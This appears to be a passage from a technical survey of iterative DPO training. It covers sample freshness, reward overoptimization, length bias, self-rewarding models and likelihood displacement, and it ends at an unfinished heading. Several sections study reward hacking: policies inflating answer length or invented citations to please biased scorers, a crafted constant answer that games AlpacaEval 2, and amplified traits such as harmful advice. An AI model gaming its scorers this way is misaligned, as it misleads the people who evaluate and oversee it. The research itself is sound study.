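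Even under these assumptions, the first batch must contain on the order of $C(R)$ pairs. If the starting policy almost never gives a good answer, sampling from it again won't help. The paper proposes drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to vary along every feature direction. This removes the dependence on initial coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds, which suggests that varied samples can partly substitute for fresh ones from the current policy.

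The advantage also depends on what the policy has to learn. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only whether the learned reward ranks the best answer first. If the best answer beats every alternative by some minimum margin, the expected loss for that goal falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, even when they are sampled only once from the reference model. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. This doesn't contradict the coverage result, which concerns the policy's whole distribution. A deployed model usually samples from that distribution because it can't search every possible answer for the top-ranked one.

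### How fresh do the samples need to be?

An experiment in the coverage theorem paper also tested resampling on a summarization task, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. One version generated new answers in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the answers from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the version with fresh answers did clearly better, while the other stopped improving or got worse after its first pass. The same reward model scored both, so the scorer can't explain the difference. However, the fresh version also saw five times as many different pairs, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

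On general chat with Llama 3 8B, three on-policy rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 31.97% to 39.83%, then 43.16%, then 45.44%. Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.26%. These figures appear to come from single runs.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the freshness of the answers in finer steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, after every $s$ updates, copied its latest weights to the model that generated the answers. Training is fully online at $s=1$, semi-online at larger values, and offline if the weights are never copied. They also trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

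An answer checker scored the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat answers. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test. GPT-4o judged both chat tests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
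| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked about as well as refreshing them after every update ($s=1$). On chat, $s=100$ was too unstable with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, which 32 updates covered, so the policy would have gone through the whole set about three times between refreshes. The Arena-Hard score was also about 7 points lower at $s=10$ than at $s=1$. How often a developer should resample therefore depends on the task and the number of prompts.

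Less frequent copying also lets many machines generate the answers for a whole interval in parallel, without waiting for each update. With batches of 128 pairs, a round of 20,000 pairs takes about 156 updates, so a typical round of iterative DPO trains on somewhat staler answers than the $s=100$ setting. The mathematics results suggest that this much delay can be harmless, but they cover only one starting model.

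### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The table gives little reason to prefer GRPO to frequently refreshed DPO on these tasks. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, and the differences in mathematics were small.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using longer rounds in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on the same 8,000 questions, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The table compares the result with other models built on the same base. The last column averages five mathematics tests, including the two shown.

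| Model | Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 64.8 | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.0 | 47.7 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO, 200,000 questions | 76.8 | 62.5 | 47.0 |
| DPO-VP | Iterative DPO, 8,000 questions | 74.8 | 67.5 | 48.2 |

Tu and colleagues say their DPO-VP model reaches the level of reinforcement learning. The averages support this only roughly. One of the five tests, AIME24, has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer would raise the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero. On MATH500, the largest of the tests shown, DPO-VP trailed both reinforcement learning models. It made up the difference mainly on AMC23, which has 40 problems.

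The saving in computation is clearer. DPO-VP took about a day on four A800 GPUs, compared with a day on eight A100s for PURE-VR and a day and a half on 32 H100s for SimpleRL-Zero. Performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and later 1.2 to get more varied answers, which brought further gains. They still concluded that DPO explores too little to keep improving over long training.

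The gain also depends on the starting model. In their single-round experiments, the best version of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 56.7 to 64.0, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4 to 26.5. Both this study and Lanchantin's used fairly short solutions from models released in 2024, so their finding that iterative DPO can match reinforcement learning may not hold for the long reasoning that current models use.

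### Can an offline method get the same benefit?

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, from September 2026, begins with the puzzle of why iterative DPO does better than DPO trained on the original preference pairs, even when its reward model learns only from those pairs. The reward model's labels on new answers can't contain any information about preferences that wasn't in the original pairs.

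The researchers simulated human preferences with a "golden" reward model and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes. A separate preference model trained on the same pairs also estimated the true preference probabilities better than the DPO policy's implicit rewards did, and judged newly generated answers more accurately. The researchers conclude that much of the gap comes from having this separate model, though they accept that fresh samples probably contribute too.

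Their method, DP3O, therefore trains a separate preference model but keeps the original answers. Instead of telling DPO that the chosen answer certainly wins, it partly replaces that label with the preference model's estimated probability $\hat p$. For a label of $\hat p$ alone, the derivative of the loss with respect to the implicit margin is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\hat p.$$

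Training stops changing the margin $z$ once $\sigma(z)$ equals $\hat p$, the estimated chance of winning. If $\hat p$ is 75%, the margin settles at about 1.1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing it.

DP3O performed comparably to iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%, which makes it a reasonable choice when generating answers takes a lot of compute. But a better preference model can't fully explain the advantage of iterative training, because resampling still helped in the Pythia summarization experiment, where both versions used the same reward model. DP3O can't correct a mistake that the policy first develops during training, because no answer in its dataset contains that mistake.

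### The mismatch that resampling leaves

Answers gradually become out of date within a round, as the semi-online results show. Sampling fresh answers also doesn't broaden the range of prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training on chat prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The policy was learning from its own latest answers throughout, but the data no longer included mathematics. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts raised accuracy to 57.3%, with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 65.6%, slightly higher than from chat training alone.

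The choice of reference model can add another kind of drift. Suppose a scorer gives cheerful answers an undeserved bonus of 0.05. With $\beta=0.1$ and a fixed reference, optimal training multiplies the odds of a cheerful answer by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, regardless of the number of rounds. If the reference resets each round, the earlier formula implies that the bonus compounds, multiplying the odds by $e^{2.5}$, about 12, after five rounds.

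For this reason, *Coverage Improvement* advises against using the previous policy as the reference. It offers an alternative for methods that learn from the size of score differences. The reference can move if the developer subtracts what the policy has already learned from the reward:

$$\hat r_k=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}.$$

The next optimum is then $\pi_k e^{\hat r_k/\beta}=\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalization, which is the same as with a fixed reference. In the paper's chat experiments, REBEL, a method that resets the reference without this correction, peaked at a length-controlled win rate of 43.81% in the third round and fell to 42.90% by the fifth. A version with a weaker correction was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.07%. These results fit the theory, but differences of about a point are weak evidence.

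Lanchantin and colleagues had the opposite problem when they kept the reference fixed during online DPO on mathematics. Answers became much shorter and the validation reward fell. Updating the reference prevented this. They suspect the collapse happened because the policy's answers fell into two groups, very short and very long. A fixed reference therefore doesn't guarantee stable training, even though it limits cumulative drift in theory.

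### Do a model's traits grow over the rounds?

The cheerful scorer example assumes perfect optimization, but Roe and colleagues looked for similar growth in actual training. They gave a model a trait and repeatedly trained it to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. The traits they tested with DPO were superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, misanthropy and a tendency to give harmful advice. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the initially seeded model's.

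Traits grew across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the last checkpoint. When each round instead restarted from the original model, only one tested configuration amplified a trait. It used a constant learning rate and a large dataset per round, and the trait still stopped growing after the second round.

Traits grew much less often without preference pairs. In one set of experiments, models repeatedly learned to imitate documents that earlier versions had written, restarting from the original model each time. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Each round of imitation tends to lose some of a trait, whereas these preference pairs kept pushing the policy away from the original model.

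The changes can be hard to notice. In one closely examined DPO run, the judge's coherence rating fell only slightly, but the average sentence had become drastically shorter by the fourth round. These experiments probably overstate the danger for an ordinary loop, where both answers usually come from the current policy and a trait should grow steadily only if the scorer tends to favour it. The tests also used just 12 questions per trait. The practical advice is to measure unwanted traits that a scorer might reward, such as flattery, and to limit how many rounds build directly on one another.

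### Stopping when a round no longer helps

Another option is to treat each round as a proposal that the developer can reject. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MORPH* with a content-search system. Their model, which is not a language model, takes examples such as clickbait videos in one particular style and generates a query vector to find more like them. A good query returns items with both the unwanted attribute and the right style. The training loss is much like DPO's, but it uses the model's error in reconstructing a query in place of the query's log-probability.

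In each round, the current model generates new queries, and the real search engine scores them alongside a fixed set of constructed queries. The controls on drift work as follows:

1. Training lasts for only about one pass over the new pairs.
2. The reference is always the original fine-tuned model.
3. The developers test the round's saved checkpoints on examples held out from training and pick the best.
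4. They accept that checkpoint only if it scores strictly higher than the best model so far. Otherwise training stops and they keep the earlier model, which may be the original one.

An extra loss term also keeps the model near its original training target, and a filter removes any pair whose winning query matches the style less well than the losing one.

The full procedure improved the search results in seven of eight test settings. In one of the seven, the share of results with both properties rose from 11.37% to 17.36%. In the eighth setting, which used styles absent from training, that share fell from 8.99% to 8.64%, although two further training runs improved on the starting model there. The validation examples came from the training side of the data, so they couldn't reliably reveal a loss on new styles.

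The acceptance rule also used only the combined score. In one setting that score rose from 10.72% to 21.42%, while the share of results in the right style fell from 92% to 67%. Liu and colleagues' main ablations remove the repeated rounds or the pair filter, so they don't show how much the fixed reference or the acceptance rule contributed. For a language model, the same rule would need held-out tests that cover unfamiliar prompts and unwanted traits, preferably with a different scorer from the one used to build the pairs.

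## How far can the scorer be trusted as the rounds go on?

Fresh samples keep the training data close to what the policy writes, but the scorer's ratings still determine which answers the policy learns to imitate. If the scorer overrates some kind of answer, every round can make that kind more common. Scores may then keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or even falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

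### Why the top-scored answer is usually overrated

Suppose a score $s$ is an answer's true quality $q$ plus an error $e$ that averages zero. If the two vary independently and normally, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected error in an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. If errors vary half as much as quality, a fifth of the top answer's lead over the average is error. If they vary as much as quality, half of it is. More samples find better answers but also increase the error in the winner. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the best of five answers scores about 1.6 points above average and the best of sixteen about 2.5, and half of each lead is error.

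Random errors mostly just weaken training, because they favour no particular kind of answer and partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, whereas systematic errors don't cancel. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers contain an invented citation, and the scorer always ranks such an answer first. With 16 samples per prompt, 28% of prompts will have at least one such answer, and one will become the chosen answer. If training then raises the share of answers with invented citations to 10%, 81% of prompts will be affected in the next round.

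A fixed reward model also gets less reliable as the policy changes. It was trained on comparisons between certain models' answers, and it is most accurate on similar text. DPO training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in those comparisons. The reward model's mistakes on such text go uncorrected because it has few or no labelled examples of it.

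### Evidence from DPO

Ordinary DPO has no separate scorer to exploit, but it can still overoptimize its implicit reward. Rafael Rafailov and others showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). As DPO and two related methods moved the policy further from the reference model, quality eventually fell, much as it does in classic RLHF. This often happened before training had finished one pass over the data.

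*TPMM-DPO* reports a decline in the third round of iterative DPO. The researchers trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and used a reward model to label new pairs each round. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the labeled pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO. The reference model in the last two columns was a merger of earlier checkpoints.

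| Labels flipped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Without flipped labels, plain iterative DPO was still improving in the third round, so the decline came with noise that the researchers had added. They call the decline overoptimization, but with 10% of labels flipped, the average score from the reward model also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. A policy that was exploiting the reward model would have kept scoring higher. The result is better evidence that labelling noise can build up when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference than it is of overoptimization.

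Merging works directly on the models' parameters. If $\theta^{(t)}$ are the parameters after round $t$, the merged reference has

$$\theta^*=\sum_t\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad \alpha_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t\alpha_t=1.$$

The method learns the weights $\alpha_t$ by making the merged model favour chosen answers over rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the weight across checkpoints. Older checkpoints weren't trained on the latest round's mistakes, so including them should make the reference steadier. With 10% of labels flipped, the learned weights reached 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a simple average and 63.0% without the spreading bonus.

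Merging also added 6.9 points when no labels were flipped, so protection against noise can't fully explain the gain. When most labels were wrong, training failed even with merging. All these results come from one small model, and random flips poorly approximate the errors of a scorer with a consistent bias.

### Length as the main example

Scorers often favour long answers, and this bias is the clearest test case because it is easy to measure. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first compared single rounds of DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, varying where the answers came from and what ranked them. PairRM is a reward model that ranks answers by comparing them.

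| Answers written by | Ranked by | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 1,664 |
| Other models | PairRM | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| The policy | PairRM | 23.7% | 2,198 |

Changing the ranker made little difference. Training on the policy's own answers raised the win rate, but it also made answers 35% longer with the same prompts and ranker. Shen and colleagues then spread a fixed total number of pairs over more rounds, which raised the peak score but made the growth in length worse.

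Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to how similar the policy's own answers are. The chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 on a sentence-similarity measure when the policy wrote both, and 0.64 when other models did. The policy's log-probabilities for its own chosen and rejected answers differed by only 2.6 nats on average, compared with about 100 nats for the other models' answers. They suspect that the ranker struggles to order such similar answers and that forcing the policy to separate them distorts its training, but they didn't test this directly. Another possibility is that when two answers have much the same content, length is one of the few differences a biased ranker can respond to.

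Their remedy changes the DPO margin. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses $z=\beta(s_\theta-s_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while AIPO uses

$$z'=\beta\big(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$, leaving out the common factor $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, AIPO raises the weight to 0.62 if the reference's log-probability is 10 nats higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, and lowers it to 0.38 if it is 10 nats lower. Training therefore relies less on pairs that the scorer and the reference rank differently.

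This acts partly as a length penalty. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so a pair with a longer chosen answer tends to get less weight. The correlation between $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the difference in length was −0.47, so length explains only part of the variation in $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Another drawback, in principle, is that the method also gives less weight to pairs where the scorer is right and the reference is wrong. AIPO also adds a likelihood term because the new margin alone lowered the probability of both answers.

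With Llama 3 8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method that used the same prompt source and ranker, reached 38.8% with answers averaging 2,066. AIPO's advantage was smaller on Mistral 7B, where it scored 29.6% and an earlier iterative DPO model scored 26.4% with answers about 300 characters longer. Shen and colleagues tuned their method on Mistral Nemo and chose each model's checkpoint by its Arena-Hard score, so the comparison may favor AIPO slightly.

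Answer length grew most in the Direct Nash Optimization experiments by Tsai and colleagues, where Mistral's average answer went from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365 and finally 7,506 over three rounds. The only control for length in the ratings was the rubric's point for concision. When Mistral Large rated the answers instead, the average reached 8,264 characters after one round.

Answers don't always grow this much. When training began with supervised fine-tuning, Mistral's answers averaged only 2,030 characters after three rounds. That version also had a lower length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o (12.58% compared with 18.44%). GPT-4o didn't always rate longer answers higher. At the start of the third round, the policy's sampled answers were about twice as long as the teacher's, but GPT-4o gave them a lower average rating (4.13 compared with 4.66).

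Tsai and colleagues say that exploitation would make answers longer, but that longer answers alone don't prove it. Comparing answers of equal length would be a more direct test, and an independent judge would also help because GPT-4o has several roles in these runs. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which judges favoured models trained on the judge's own data, with an average bias of about 24% on that study's measure. Correcting for length also doesn't stop every way of exploiting a judge. In another demonstration they cite, a model giving the same specially crafted answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

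### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, the policy is also the scorer. Yuan and colleagues hoped that better instruction following would make the model a better judge, so the scorer would improve along with the policy. But the model may repeat the same mistake in both roles. If it has learned a false date, it may write that date and then mark it as correct.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up, also has the model judge its own judgements and uses the results to train it to grade better. Shen and colleagues list length-controlled win rates of 39.4% for this method and 34.9% for Self-Rewarding, both starting from Llama 3 8B. On Arena-Hard the difference was under a point. In their own test on Mistral 7B, pairs ranked by PairRM gave 23.9%, while pairs from the model's own grades gave 21.0%. Using Mixtral, a larger language model, as the judge did no better,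 at 20.5%. So the problem may be partly how these models grade, not only that they grade their own work.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more basic problem. A model trained with DPO contains two scorers: the grades it writes when asked to judge, and the implicit reward from the DPO formula. In a self-rewarding Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in all three rounds. If two scorers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ make independent errors, they disagree with probability

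$$a(1-b)+b(1-a),$$

which equals one half only if at least one of them is right half the time. Their errors may not be independent, but disagreement this high suggests that at least one scorer was little better than chance.

The disagreement was almost as high on pairs the model had just trained on. DPO had fitted the implicit reward to the previous judge's labels for those pairs, so the new judge was probably contradicting the old one about half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved or may never have become reliable. Either way, at least one round probably used very poor labels.

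Their remedy trains on a pair only if both scorers prefer the same answer. If each scorer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of those labels are correct. Agreement helps much less when the scorers share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so Zhou and colleagues also subtract a length penalty and average over several judging prompts. They report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate. But their method also trains the two scorers to agree. As the scorers' errors become more alike, agreement becomes weaker evidence that a label is right.

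### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. Their proof assumes that the reward is the model's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so the answer a model finds most likely gets the highest reward. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. The theorem limits this share with two terms:

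$$F_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The bound holds with high probability and leaves out logarithmic factors. $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is larger when that model is less sure. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two answers. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model's uncertainty soon has little effect on the bound.

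But the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. With this reward and a reference that resets each round, the optimal next policy is proportional to $\pi_t^{1+1/\beta}$. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. With $\beta=1$, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Over three rounds, the first answer's share rises to 46%, then 58%, then 73%, while the right answer's share falls to 25%. By the theorem's measure, this is success. If the right answer had started as the most likely, the same process would have made it dominant.

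The result therefore explains how self-rewarding can help when a model's first choice is usually right. It doesn't directly cover Yuan's method, where the model writes out a grade that may reflect knowledge its log-probabilities don't.

### Self-labels compared with true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles with known answers to measure what self-labelling loses. The puzzles involve islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and they get harder as the number of islanders grows. The model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, checked each of its own solutions several times. The researchers counted a solution as correct if enough checks approved it and as wrong if enough rejected it, and they discarded the rest.

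The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four random seeds for generating the test answers.

| DPO rounds | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-labelled | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three self-labelled | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
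| One with true labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One self-labelled, then one with true labels | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Two self-labelled, then one with true labels | 85.0 | 61.9 | 25.0 | 52.6 |

Three self-labelled rounds did slightly worse than a single round with true labels, even at the best of four approval thresholds. That threshold gave 44.1% accuracy, and the others gave 40.4% to 42.6%. Averaged over the thresholds, accuracy was 42.2% after the second round and 42.4% after the third, so the third round barely helped.

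A true-label round still raised accuracy to about 53%. In a related experiment whose second round used puzzles with four or five people, a self-labelled round followed by a true-label round reached 53.3%, the same as two true-label rounds. The opposite order reached at most 48.0%. A developer with few reliable labels may therefore do better to save them for the last round, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

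The gap also depends on the model's size. Self-labelling made the 1-billion-parameter Gemma worse at most thresholds. The 12-billion-parameter model criticized and revised its own solutions, and training it on pairs of a solution it had rejected and a revision it had approved brought it to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% from true labels.

The gains were smaller on more open-ended prompts, some of which had no checkable answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and hardly changed on GSM8K.

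Qi and colleagues also found that self-labelling made the model's first attempt more accurate but barely changed the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. This fits the theory's account that the model had become more likely to give solutions it could already find but hadn't learned to solve many new problems.

### What answer checkers fix and what they miss

An answer checker doesn't inherit the policy's mistakes, and its standard doesn't change as the policy improves. But it passes some faulty reasoning, may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and can't judge open-ended answers.

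Real tasks often have several requirements, each with its own scorer. A mathematics answer, for example, might need both the right format and the right result. Developers may want to check whether each scorer still works on the latest policy's answers, but Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the obvious test can mislead them.

Suppose the test measures how often the format scorer ranks a fully successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. Let $q$ be the share of failures that have the right format but the wrong result. A perfect format scorer beats every badly formatted failure and ties with the rest, so its result is

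$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac q2.$$

As the policy learns the format, nearly all remaining failures are wrong results, so even a perfect format scorer drops towards 0.5, the level of guessing. On GSM8K, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96 after DPO, and a learned format scorer fell from 0.919 to 0.506. It still scored 0.995 on badly formatted answers alone.

A developer who trusts the falling figure may retrain a scorer that works and make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested retraining on scorers for heart-recording analysis programs, which had to fit a device's speed and memory limits. The original scorers separated valid from invalid programs almost perfectly. After retraining on the latest programs, with overall success as the label, neural network scorers fell to about 0.9 on older programs and decision-tree scorers to between 0.52 and 0.57. Using the correct labels for the device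 limits didn't always prevent the damage, because the latest programs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding older programs, including failures, prevented it in every setting. The scorers were small, so the effect may differ in size for large reward models, but keeping a fixed set of old failures for testing takes little effort.

### A good selector can still build bad pairs

DPO trains only on the pairs, not the scores, so two scoring rules that produce the same pairs result in exactly the same training, as Cieślak and Łubiński note. But two rules that select the same best answer can still produce different pairs, because they may select different answers to reject.

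The test used a language model that proposed engine designs. A successful design had to be feasible and close to a target mass. Each scoring rule produced 4,000 preference pairs from the same candidates. The table shows how often each trained model produced a successful design when the same selection rule picked one of its 16 attempts.

| Rule used to rank designs for the pairs | Success |
|---|---|
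| Feasible designs first, then by mass | 75.8% |
| Feasibility score plus mass score | 59.6% |
| Feasibility weighted by 0.005, plus mass | 57.1% |
| Feasibility weighted by 0.1, plus mass | 77.0% |

The weight of 0.005 had worked best for picking a single design on validation data, but training on the pairs it produced gave one of the worst models. The chosen designs in those pairs were much closer to the target mass than the rejected ones but only slightly more often feasible, so the model could learn little about feasibility from them. With a weight of 0.1, the chosen and rejected designs contrasted in both properties.

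Checking these contrasts before training can reveal a requirement that the pairs barely teach, but the trained policy still needs to be tested. When Cieślak and Łubiński used a similar criterion to choose the weight for the heart-recording task, the Phi model reached only 52.3%, compared with 71.5% with the rule that put valid programs first.

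## Why can training make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO can make the chosen answers less likely even if the scorer ranks every pair correctly, because the loss depends only on the implicit margin $z$. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen answer gained 2 nats and the rejected one lost 3, which gave $z=0.5$. If the chosen answer instead loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 15, then $z=0.1\times(-10+15)=0.5$. The loss is the same, but the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

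*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other answers. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that describe it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, trained on the same 100 pairs a thousand times. The table shows average log-probabilities in nats.

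| Passes over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

People don't normally train for that long, but shorter runs follow the same pattern. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model for five or six passes over the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats on average, and that of the rejected answers fell by 26.35.

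These drops are less severe than they look, because each figure is the sum of the changes over every token. If the log-probability of a 300-token answer falls by 10 nats, spread evenly, each token becomes only about 3% less likely. Whether the drop matters depends mostly on which other answers become more likely.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds in a very small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output a single token indicating whether it agreed. They gave each model brief supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with DPO on just one prompt. The table shows the chosen token's largest fall in probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

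| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Conflicting tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

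When the two tokens were opposites, the tokens that gained the most probability were variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" without the capital. When the two tokens were close in meaning, some of the probability went to words that contradicted both. Earlier explanations for the drop in the preferred answer's probability included long answers, conflicts between training examples and the initial fine-tuning. None of these can be necessary, since the drop also occurred when training on one prompt with one-token answers, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning.

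The cause lies in how a model computes its next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$, and scores each token $v$ by multiplying $h$ with a vector $W_v$ that belongs to that token. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. The score of any other token therefore changes in proportion to

$$W_v\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}).$$

As a toy example, suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ by $1-2=-1$, which lowers the score of No by 1 and Never by 2, and raises the score of Yes by 1. If the model started with 10% on Yes, 70% on No and 20% on Never, it ends up with 49%, 46% and 5%. It has learned the preference, since No is now 9.5 times as likely as Never instead of 3.5 times, but its most likely answer is now Yes. This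 happens because subtracting the vector for Never from the vector for No cancels what they have in common and leaves a difference that points away from both.

For longer answers, the hidden representations along the way matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer. From their theory, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

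$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and predict that the chosen answer loses more probability when the score is high. To test this, they sorted two public preference datasets by the score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the sets matched the order of the losses exactly. The pairs with the highest scores made their chosen answers much less likely, and those with the lowest scores made them more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the losses, so two answers can differ in wording and still be too similar in this sense. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer that was longer than the chosen one.

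### How training on refusals reduced refusals

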